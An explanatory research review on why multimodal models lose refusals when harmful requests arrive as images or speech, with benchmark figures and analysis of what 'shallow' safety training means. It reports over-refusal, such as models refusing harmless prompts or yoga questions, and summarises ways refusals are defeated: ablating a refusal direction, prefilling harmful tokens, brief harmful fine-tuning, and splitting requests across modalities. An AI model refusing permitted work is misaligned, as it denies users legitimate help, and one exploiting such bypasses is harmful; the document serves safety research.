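# What the loss of refusals on image and speech inputs shows about the depth of safety training

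## How are models taught to refuse, and how do images and speech reach them?

Refusal means that a chat model declines a request, usually because its developer has judged that an answer could do harm. Developers train this behaviour into large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of these models now also accept images, recorded speech and video. Researchers call the form of an input its modality, and they have found that some models decline a harmful request in typed text but help with the same request when it arrives as an image or as speech. Modality-induced safety loss is this drop in refusals when a request's form changes but its meaning does not. It matters to the debate about how deep safety training goes, because a common argument is that if a model's refusals disappear when the form changes, they were never tied to an understanding of harm.

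### Refusal training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and seldom declines anything. Developers add most of the refusal behavior later, during post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced the origin of refusal in OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes copies from intermediate stages of training. He compared the internal signal that separates refused from answered requests in the chat model with its closest precursor in the base model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. That is about twice what he would expect by chance, so the base model held only a faint precursor.

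Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, writes or generates a suitable refusal for each, and adjusts the model until the refusal becomes the likely response. The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers.

Preference training comes next. Each request has two answers, one marked as better, and the model learns from the comparison. Such pairs are easy to make. For one of its baselines, *QA-LIGN* (2025) had two versions of the same Llama model answer 1,600 harmful prompts, and marked the safety-tuned version's answers as preferred and the "uncensored" version's as rejected. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Other developers use such comparisons to train a separate reward model,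 which scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The model learns to refuse from examples, without the developer having to define harm. Any feature that separates the refused examples from the answered ones can serve as a cue, so training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal training on harmful political prompts alone cut unsafe behaviour on broader safety benchmarks from about 26% to 0.1%, but the same model's refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark rose from 2% to 74%. The paper acknowledges that its safety gain cannot be separated from this over-refusal. Later training can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed models from supervised fine-tuning into preference training on ordinary chat conversations, and their refusal rates fell by 6.8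 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the text used in the last stretch of pretraining.

Most of the examples in refusal training have been text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, say this is because unsafe images and videos with suitable answers are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences, so multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model inside them. Text prompts are easier to produce in large numbers. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into templates and refilled them to get more than a million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, because the existing text data was heavily skewed towards English. Safety data with pictures does now exist. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), for example, used image-text examples to train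 three vision-language models, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training that used contrasting pairs of pictures.

### From a recording to an answer

Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), first converts a spoken question into a spectrogram, a table of how strong each of 128 frequency bands is from moment to moment. An encoder, a neural network with roughly 0.6 billion adjustable parameters, then compresses the table into one vector (a list of numbers) for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a four-second question becomes 50 vectors. A projector maps these vectors into the input space of the backbone, the language model that processes them.

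A picture likewise passes through its own vision encoder. For typed text, the model only has to split the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and look up a vector for each. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the path for a non-text input x as e = P(E(x)), where E is the encoder and P the projector. The model joins the vectors e to those of any typed text and passes the whole sequence through the layers of the backbone, which then produces the answer token by token. Whether that answer is a refusal depends on how the backbone processes the sequence.

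This route produces no written transcript unless the model includes one in its answer. If the backbone learned to refuse from typed examples, its refusals can carry over to a spoken request only to the extent that the encoder and projector produce vectors that the backbone treats like those of the typed words.

### Three ways to build such a system

In the oldest design, a separate speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the language model receives only the transcript. Refusal training then works about as well on speech as on typed text, apart from transcription errors, but the model loses the speaker's tone and any background sound. Testing such a product with spoken requests shows almost nothing about how a language model handles sound.

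Other developers take a finished language model, already trained on text to refuse unsafe requests, and attach an encoder and a projector to it. Safety is most clearly inherited from the language model in this arrangement, because the training on images or sounds comes later and often includes few unsafe examples.

In joint training, the backbone itself learns from several modalities. The boundary with the previous design is blurred, because Qwen also built Qwen3-Omni from an existing text model and kept that model locked while it trained the projectors and encoders. It then unlocked everything and trained on about 2 trillion tokens, including 0.57 trillion of text, 0.77 trillion of audio and 0.82 trillion of images. Its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, including 1.99 trillion of audio (Qwen, 2026). Qwen then post-trained both models on conversations that included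 text, pictures and sound. With this design, the developer can teach refusals in every modality after the modalities have been combined. But the developer does not have to do so, and a jointly trained model may still have learned its refusals mainly from text.

Even after joint training, Qwen found that Qwen3.5-Omni's answers to spoken queries were much worse than its answers to typed ones. To narrow the gap, the team had the model answer the typed version of a query, then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version. This training would also carry refusals over to speech if the queries included harmful ones, though Qwen's stated purpose was to improve the answers to spoken queries.

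### Counting refusals

Suppose a tester types 100 harmful requests into a model, then plays it recordings of the same requests. Each typed request and its recording form a matched pair, meaning two inputs with the same content in different forms, given to the same model. The figures below are invented.

| What the model did | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 92 | 71 |
| Gave harmful help | 5 | 20 |
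| Did neither | 3 | 9 |

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. Here it is 92% for typed requests and 71% for spoken ones, a drop of 21 percentage points. The unsafe compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of requests that receive harmful help. It rises by only 15 points, from 5% to 20%, because the responses in the bottom row, such as vague replies and answers to misheard questions, also increase. A model that often misrecognizes speech can therefore refuse much less often without an equal rise in harmful help.

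Totals also don't show how the model responds to both forms of the same request. The 92 and 71 could come from 69 requests that the model refuses in both forms, 23 that it refuses only when typed, 2 only when spoken, and 6 that it refuses in neither form. The 23 are the cases of interest, and identifying them requires matched pairs. Measuring over-refusal requires a further set of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the table above.

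D'Incà and colleagues detect refusals by looking for stock phrases such as an apology, which is quick but can miss a refusal in unusual words. Wang and colleagues have another language model judge each answer. They also take care to keep the content the same across modalities. For image-only and speech-only inputs, they convert the original wording directly, and they rejected pictures from an image generator because a generated illustration drifts from the meaning of the sentence. If the content changed, a fall in refusals could come from that as easily as from the change of modality.

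### Looking inside the model

Each layer of the backbone produces a vector, called an activation, for every position in the input. Throughout the debate, researchers use two tools on these activations.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) used one on a multilingual model to identify the language of the input. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. The activations evidently differed much less between languages in the middle of the network. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

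Steering tests for use. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running and watches whether the output changes. To steer refusals one needs a direction to push in, and the standard recipe is a subtraction of two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

In a simplified example where activations have only two numbers, suppose harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The refusal direction r is the difference, (3, 0). Adding r to a harmless request's activation of (1, 2) gives (4, 2), which resembles a harmful request along that direction. Removing the direction from (4, 2) leaves (0, 2). In general, removal replaces an activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

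Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction at each layer and at several positions after the instruction, averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the candidate that worked best on a validation set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that they might be dangerous.

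The result became a reference point for the claim that safety training is thin, although even in 2024 compliance rates varied widely. When Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent in the models' weights, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but 79.9% without it.

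Later work still finds that steering changes refusals, but casts doubt on the claim that a single direction controls them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Removing a direction was more selective, since taking out the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50%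 on the kinds unrelated to safety.

The size of the effect also varies by model. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steered eight models to counter a rise in refusals caused by added text, and reversed between 41% and 92% of that rise. Random directions of the same length barely changed refusals, so this particular direction does control the behaviour, though only partly. The subtraction alone cannot distinguish a signal of harm from a signal of refusal, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in the averages. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent the two separately.

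The method extends to multimodal models. D'Incà and colleagues computed refusal directions from text alone and used them to steer three models as they described images. In the great majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, which suggests that they use some of the same internal mechanisms for text and images. At one layer of Gemma 3, however, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. The researchers traced such failures to modality drift, the average shift in activations when content is presented in another modality. Images had moved the activations along the refusal direction regardless of what they depicted.

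## What does the argument claim, and what does it mean by shallow?

The inference from lost refusals to shallow safety training has four premises:

1. The typed request and the picture or recording ask for the same thing.
2. The model can read both.
3. The model refuses the typed request and helps with the other.
4. A model that refuses a request because it understands the harm will refuse the same request in any other form it can read.

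If all four premises hold, the refusal of the typed request did not rest on an understanding of harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Researchers can check the first three for each matched pair. Premise 4 is a general claim about how refusal works, and counting refusals cannot establish it. A further assumption is needed to conclude, as people often do, that the refusal depended on a surface feature. A surface feature is a property of the input's form, such as its wording, that can change while the meaning stays the same. A model might instead respond to something between surface features and harm, such as the topic of a request, without understanding what a person could do with the answer.

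Wang and colleagues give premise 4 a mathematical form. Let X be the typed request, Y its converted version, S the meaning they share and h the model's activations. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A good conversion keeps I(X;S) ≈ I(Y;S). Processing cannot add information about the meaning, so I(S;h(X)) ≤ I(S;X), and likewise for Y. If the model also extracts meaning robustly, they expect I(S;h(X)) ≈ I(S;h(Y)), and therefore similar responses to both inputs. But the inequality sets only an upper limit, so the activations could carry nearly all the meaning of the typed request and half the meaning of the spoken one. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption of robust extraction. Two sets of activations can also hold the same information in different arrangements, and only one arrangement may trigger a refusal.

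### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than most research on spoken requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why users could still get harmful answers from models after extensive safety training. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in an unusual form without learning to refuse harmful ones in that form.

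The argument's clearest example used text in a standard character encoding, which looks like gibberish to most people but which large models had apparently learned to read in pretraining. GPT-4 helped with one of 32 harmful requests in plain English and with 11 in the strongest version of the encoded test. Claude v1.3 helped with none in plain English and with 12 in the encoded test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, helped with only one encoded request, and 91% of its responses were classed as "unclear" because it could not read the encoding.

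That strongest version also changed the form of the answer. When only the form of the request changed, GPT-4 helped with three of the 32 and Claude with none. This second variant more closely resembles a change of modality, and its effect was much smaller.

A year later the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied both causes to multimodal models. Pictures and speech fit the description of mismatched generalization well, since many models can follow spoken instructions although most of their refusal training was typed. But Wei and colleagues made a claim about what the training covered, which is separate from whether a model understands harm. They acknowledged that they could confirm their claim only indirectly, because the developers kept their models' details private. A model could understand why a typed request is dangerous and still have learned to refuse only typed requests. Premise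 4 is the step from poor coverage to missing understanding, and it needs its own support.

Research on shortcut learning offers some support. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures that always show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with this layout almost perfectly, but does no better than chance when the shapes swap places, because it learned their locations. No test with the original layout could have revealed this, since rules based on shape and location give the same answers there.

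A benchmark of typed harmful requests has the same weakness. A model can score well on it by refusing harmful meanings or by refusing wording that resembles the training examples, and a test in a new form can distinguish the two. The parallel is limited because a star is just as visible in the wrong corner, whereas a recording passes through an encoder and a projector that may lose part of the request. If they do, the new form changes both the cue and how well the model can read the input.

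### Four senses of "shallow"

Researchers use "shallow" to describe at least four properties of refusal: how far into the answer it extends, how wide a range of inputs triggers it, how much it draws on the model's knowledge of harm, and how durable it is.

**Depth in the answer.** Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and ran the same answers through the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position k they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

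D(k) = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions agree. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the chat model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, D is about 2.65. If the split later in the response is 50–50 in the chat model and 45–55 in the base model, D is about 0.005. The real curves were also high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

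Qi and colleagues also showed that a few words at the start of an answer can change whether a model refuses. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when they started its answer with a short apology and refusal. The chat version went from almost no harmful answers to 42.1% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. They attribute this to how models are trained. Human writers rarely produce training examples that begin to help and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates the later parts of a harmful answer, so it is not penalised for them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that under standard methods the training signal stays concentrated on the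 early tokens.

This kind of shallowness can be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers, and its staged method raised the average for positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, also reports a large and sustained divergence from the base model on harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models in general as shallow, but it cites the 2024 result as evidence and presents new measurements only for its own method.

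Refusal is shallow in its **range of inputs** if only inputs similar to the training examples trigger it. This is how mismatched generalization appears in the model's behaviour.

**Use of knowledge.** A model may have information about harm that plays no part in its refusals. Premise 4 concerns this sense of "shallow", which is the hardest to test because a researcher has to show both what the model knows and whether the refusal depends on it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

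Refusal can also be shallow in the sense that it is easy to remove, either by editing activations, as Arditi and colleagues did, or by further training. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

A model can have one of these properties without another. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2 on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it in only 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% before, so it could now usually refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. But further training on harmful examples could remove these refusals.

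In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that refusals failed early in the answer even though information about harm was available. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in 0.4% of cases on one benchmark. But when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a probe on the activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Inserting the marker alone often made a model stop and refuse. In Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the refusal rate from below 25% to over 95%. The recovered refusals suggest that these models could act on the information the probe found.

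A model can also refuse broadly without using much knowledge. One that declines every request would still refuse them all when the modality changed. *Safety for Whom?* tested whether nine models could identify the intended action and resulting harm in spoken requests, and found that Muse Spark often refused harmful requests without showing that it understood them. Such results depend on what the model writes. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) counts a generic refusal as a failure to recognise the harm, so a model that understood the danger but declined in one short sentence would be scored the same as one that didn't understand it.

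| Sense | Refusal is shallow if | Does a change of modality test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in the answer | training changed mainly the first words of the response | No |
| Range of inputs | only inputs like the training examples trigger it | Yes, directly |
| Use of knowledge | it does not draw on what the model knows about harm | Only together with other evidence |
| Durability | a little retraining or a small internal edit removes it | No |

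How far safety training reaches into an answer may still affect how much safety is lost with images or speech. If safety depends on the first few words of the answer, a picture or recording that makes those words only slightly less likely can let through a complete harmful answer. A model that could refuse partway through would have a second chance to stop. Switching from text to images or speech does not test whether safety depends on the first few words or whether the model can refuse later.

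### Other ways to lose a refusal

In cognitive science, competence is what a person or animal knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence on a bad telephone line still knows the language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks when a failure reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial or peripheral. A missing refusal is a failure of performance. People who argue that safety training is shallow take it as evidence about competence, but it has at least four other possible explanations.

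The model may have misread the request, in which case premise 2 is false. Misreading lowers refusals more than it raises harmful help. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) used questions that span several pictures to compare two models with versions trained to reason, and found that better understanding of the prompt went with more harmful answers. Some models had looked safe because they did not understand the question. Partial misreading is more troublesome, because a model could catch the topic of a recording but miss the one word that made the request dangerous, and its answer might still count as harmful help.

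Perhaps the model read every word but did not infer the harm, which can also happen with text alone. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned reasoning models on typed text. Both were safe in 100% of cases when the harmful aim could be found directly, but were less reliable when they had to piece it together from fragments. The same two models refused 41.2% and 36.4% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before the safety tuning, so they were hardly reluctant to refuse. A word-for-word recording requires little extra inference, but a photograph that replaces a description requires more, as does a request split between text and a picture. This is relevant to the results of Wang and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still refused more than 90% of requests in a single modality and the large losses appeared when the request was spread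 over two.

A third possibility is that the model recognised the harm but this did not trigger a refusal. A model recognises harm when it identifies the request as harmful, as shown by its answers to questions or by its activations. *V-DEAL* (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of six models and measured how far different inputs moved the activations along it. Harmful videos with harmless questions usually scored higher than harmless typed questions, but lower than harmful typed ones. The videos therefore moved the activations towards refusal, but not far enough to produce reliable refusals. This scale measures closeness to refusal, so it does not measure how well the models recognised the harm.

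This explanation directly challenges premise 4. The refusal of typed requests may have depended on recognising harm, while the link from recognition to refusal was learned on text and works poorly on other inputs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for such a link in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They recovered some of the lost refusals by subtracting modality drift from the activations, without adding any push along the refusal direction at that layer. The model could therefore still make those refusals, although we cannot tell from the experiment whether harmful meaning or harmful wording triggered them.

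Finally, adding the encoder may have damaged the backbone, because further training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 to summarise conversations, its unsafe compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's barely changed. A weakened backbone might still refuse typed requests, where its refusal signal is strongest, but fail to refuse requests made through pictures. A tester could check for damage by comparing how often the model refuses typed requests before and after the multimodal training. A high refusal rate on typed requests in the finished model is only indirect evidence against damage.

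*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) provides some evidence of that indirect kind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful typed requests on their own and 76.9% of the same requests with a harmful picture beside them. Its ability to refuse text had largely survived, so damage to the backbone cannot fully explain the drop. In some models, the presence of a picture does not by itself weaken refusal. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of requests in every condition, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when any picture was present, even a blank one.

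### How far should one loss move the odds?

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change the balance between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(loss | shallow) / P(loss | rival)

Safety training is "shallow" here if the refusals it produces do not draw on the model's knowledge of harm. The rival explanation is that they do, and that something else caused the loss of refusals on image and speech inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that this loss is 90% likely if the training is shallow and 60% likely under the rival explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which should move someone who thought shallow training 50% likely to 60%, and someone who started at 25% to 33%. The loss is weak evidence for shallow training because it is likely under both explanations. If it were only 10% likely under the rival explanation, the ratio would be 9, and 50% would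 become 90%.

With the same figures, a model that keeps its refusals on speech and pictures is stronger evidence against the argument than a model that loses them is for it. The chance that a model refuses both forms is 10% under the shallow account and 40% under the rival, so this null result cuts the odds of shallow training to a quarter of what they were.

Repeating the test on more models adds less evidence when the models share a design, or even a backbone, because their results are not independent. Ten independent losses would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. But if the usual way of attaching an encoder produces a weak link between recognition and refusal, that link will cause losses in all ten models.

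A different kind of test can move the odds more. Suppose the model has helped with a spoken request, and the tester then asks in a separate conversation whether the request in that recording is harmful. If a correct answer is 20% likely when the training is shallow and 80% likely under the rival explanation, getting one multiplies the odds that the training is shallow by 0.25. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. These figures assume that a model whose refusals don't depend on harm usually can't identify harm either. Someone who thinks such models often can would set the two likelihoods closer together, and a correct answer would then move the odds less.

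## How much refusal is lost when only the form of the request changes?

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues released AdvBench-Omni, a dataset designed to vary the form of a request while keeping its content the same. They started from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful typed instructions, and produced each instruction in 11 forms. Four forms present the whole instruction in one modality: typed text, a picture of the sentence in black letters on white, a video of the same lettering, and a synthetic voice reading it aloud. The other seven divide the instruction between modalities. To take a harmless example, a request for a story about a brave knight could be divided into typed text asking for a story about the character in the picture and a picture containing the words "a brave knight".

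The researchers tested two omni-modal models, which accept text, images, audio and video, on these inputs. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the whole requests in each modality. When the requests were divided, its refusal rate fell to about 75%, and the rate for MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model of similar size, fell to about 50%. With 520 requests in each form, chance would typically shift these rates by no more than four points either way, so it does not explain the drop.

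The result for whole requests is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which models learned to refuse typed text and so fail to refuse anything else. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still refused when the request was a recording, which has little in common with typed text except its words. But because every whole request kept the same wording, a model that had only learned to refuse certain phrases would also pass this test, provided it could read or hear them. The test therefore doesn't show whether refusal depends on phrasing.

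The same paper also compares typed and spoken versions of 200 whole requests from HarmBench, another standard set. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave safe answers to 81.3% of them when typed and 83.5% when spoken. The figures were 77.8% and 76.3% for MiniCPM-o-2.6, and 83.7% and 79.3% for a third model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Refusals fell when requests were divided, but the use of a picture or recording cannot be the whole cause, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused whole requests in the same modalities. Confused replies don't explain the drop either, because the judge was told to count answers unrelated to harm as safe, so only harmful help could lower the score. For the same reason, the rates above 90% may include some requests that the model failed to read.

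### Whole and divided requests in ten models

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, had earlier used a similar design with different requests and a different judge. They put each of 972 harmful instructions into 24 forms. Four forms carry the whole instruction in one modality. In the other 20, a typed sentence refers to a key phrase given as a picture, video or recording, or as sound and vision together. For each answer, the judge decided whether the model had understood the request, whether the answer contained harmful content and whether it was a refusal. The researchers calculated all rates from the understood requests alone, so that a failure to understand would not count as safety.

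The table shows the unsafe compliance rate, in per cent, for seven of the ten models. In the last two columns, only the key phrase changes modality, and it appears in the picture as written text.

| Model | Whole, typed | Whole, picture | Whole, speech | Divided, text and picture | Divided, text and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 36.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 40.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 19.6 |
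| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 15.6 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 62.3 | 49.8 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.7 | 22.3 | 13.0 | 40.3 | 12.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 18.1 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 12.2 |

Seven of the ten models gave less harmful help when the whole request came as a picture than when it was typed, and eight gave less when it was spoken. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is the clear exception, since its rate of harmful help more than doubled when the request came as a picture. Large losses of refusal appear mainly when the request is divided, and their size depends heavily on the model. When a divided request included a picture, MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate rose from 15.6% to 62.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed.

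The typed and spoken percentages describe slightly different sets of requests, because each excludes those the model failed to understand in that form. When whole requests were shown as video, with the words appearing one after another, all six open models understood fewer than a fifth, and the researchers left those rates out. Wang and colleagues kept the full sentence on screen and counted every answer, so their high score for video is hard to compare with these results.

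Pan and colleagues also built a measure of consistency. They first combine the unsafe compliance rate H and the refusal rate R into a safety score for each form:

s = (1 − H)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

For typed requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, H is 0.173 and R is 0.718, so s is 0.75. The consistency score is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores, so a model that is equally safe in every form scores 1. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 0.74 (σ ≈ 0.06), and MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 0.42 (σ ≈ 0.17).

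An unsafe model can still get a high score. Unified-IO2, an older model, reached 0.81 because it was unsafe almost everywhere, with an average safety score of 0.28. Since 20 of the 24 forms are divided, the measure mostly reflects how a model handles divided requests rather than what happens when a whole request changes modality.

### The untreated 3B model

Guo and colleagues' May 2026 results seem to contradict all this. As a baseline for their own method, they tested an unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on part of Omni-SafetyBench and reported unsafe compliance of 82.1% for images, 56.6% for audio and 65.6% for video. They reported no figure for typed requests, but Pan and colleagues reported 36.2% for the same model. Comparing that with the 82.1% suggests that using images raises unsafe compliance by 46 points.

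That subtraction is wrong, because the two teams counted different things. Guo and colleagues counted every understood request that the model did not refuse as unsafe, even if the answer was harmless. Under that rule, Pan and colleagues' results still show no loss of refusals, with unsafe rates of 47.4% for typed requests, 47.1% for whole pictures and 43.8% for whole recordings.

The image figure is an average, and it probably also describes divided requests. The overall average of about 65.7% that Guo and colleagues report for the benchmark matches their results only if images count three times and each of the four other forms counts once. Omni-SafetyBench has exactly three forms that combine a picture with text, and one with a picture alone. If the image figure averages those three, the comparable figure from Pan and colleagues, under the same rule, is 59.1%.

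That leaves 23 points unexplained for images and 13 for audio. Guo and colleagues used a different judge (gpt-5-mini), a sample of 500 requests and no extra system prompt, and always took the model's most probable next token. Any of these differences could matter, but they did not make the test harsher for every kind of input. For inputs that combined text, sound and vision, their rate was 43.0%, lower than the 53.3% that the earlier data give. If their video set contained whole requests and the model understood as few of them as in the earlier test, the 65.6% for video is based on fewer than 100 answers.

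A more basic problem is that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B refused only 52.6% of the typed requests it understood, whereas Premise 3 requires a model that refuses the typed request. Its results therefore cannot show much about whether refusal survives a change of form.

### A loss of 45 points in speech models

The clearest loss of refusals on whole requests comes from older models. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept speech on 350 harmful questions spoken in a synthetic voice. They asked each question five times and counted it as answered if any of the five answers was harmful. They also tested Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model they identify as the backbone of two of the five, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio.

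The recordings came with a typed prompt asking for detailed steps. For a fair comparison, the researchers also typed out each question with a similar prompt around it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered.

| Model | Backbone, typed with prompt | Audio model, typed alone | Audio model, typed with prompt | Audio model, spoken with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.8 | 19.7 | 44.0 | 77.2 |
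| Qwen2-Audio | 21.8 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 56.7 |

The paper's headline safety drop of 45 points is the difference between the average of the last column, 67.0%, and the backbone's 21.8%. But the backbone is a different model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that training on audio weakened its safety. When the audio models received the same questions as text with the prompt, they answered 36.2% of them on average. The change from text to speech therefore accounts for about 31 of the 45 points, and the other 14 were already lost in text.

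Counting a question as answered if even one of five replies is harmful also raises all the rates. If each attempt counts separately, the two models gave harmful answers to 42.4% of spoken questions and 15.2% of typed ones with the prompt, a gap of 27 points. By either count, the loss of refusals is substantial even though the wording of the requests did not change. This is the best support for premise 3 in these four studies.

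Even without audio, adding the typed prompt raised the share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered from 19.7% to 44.0%. A tester who compared the bare typed question with the prompted recording would have wrongly attributed the entire loss of about 58 points to speech.

Attaching a recording with no speech in it could also weaken refusals. Yang and colleagues typed the whole harmful question and attached between 2 and 14 seconds of silence or random noise. The share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered rose by up to 33 percentage points. As noted earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also refused fewer typed requests when a harmful picture accompanied them, though that picture had a meaning. Merely adding a second input can therefore change whether such models refuse, and this has little to do with how well they follow a spoken request.

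The results for the other three models in the study are less informative. The two SALMONN models answered 3 to 5 percentage points more questions in speech than in text, but they were built on text models without safety training and already answered most of the typed questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 0.4% of the prompted questions in text and 1.8% in speech. Google gives it a separate safety filter, so this result may be weak evidence about the model itself.

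### Judges, model size and the choice of requests

Results for whole requests differ mainly between the Qwen audio models and the later omni-modal ones. These groups differ in age, design and training, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. Size alone explains little of the difference. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Omni was safer than the 3B version on both typed and spoken requests, but neither version became less safe when the request was spoken. Whether newer and larger models lose less refusal is a separate question from how much they refuse to begin with.

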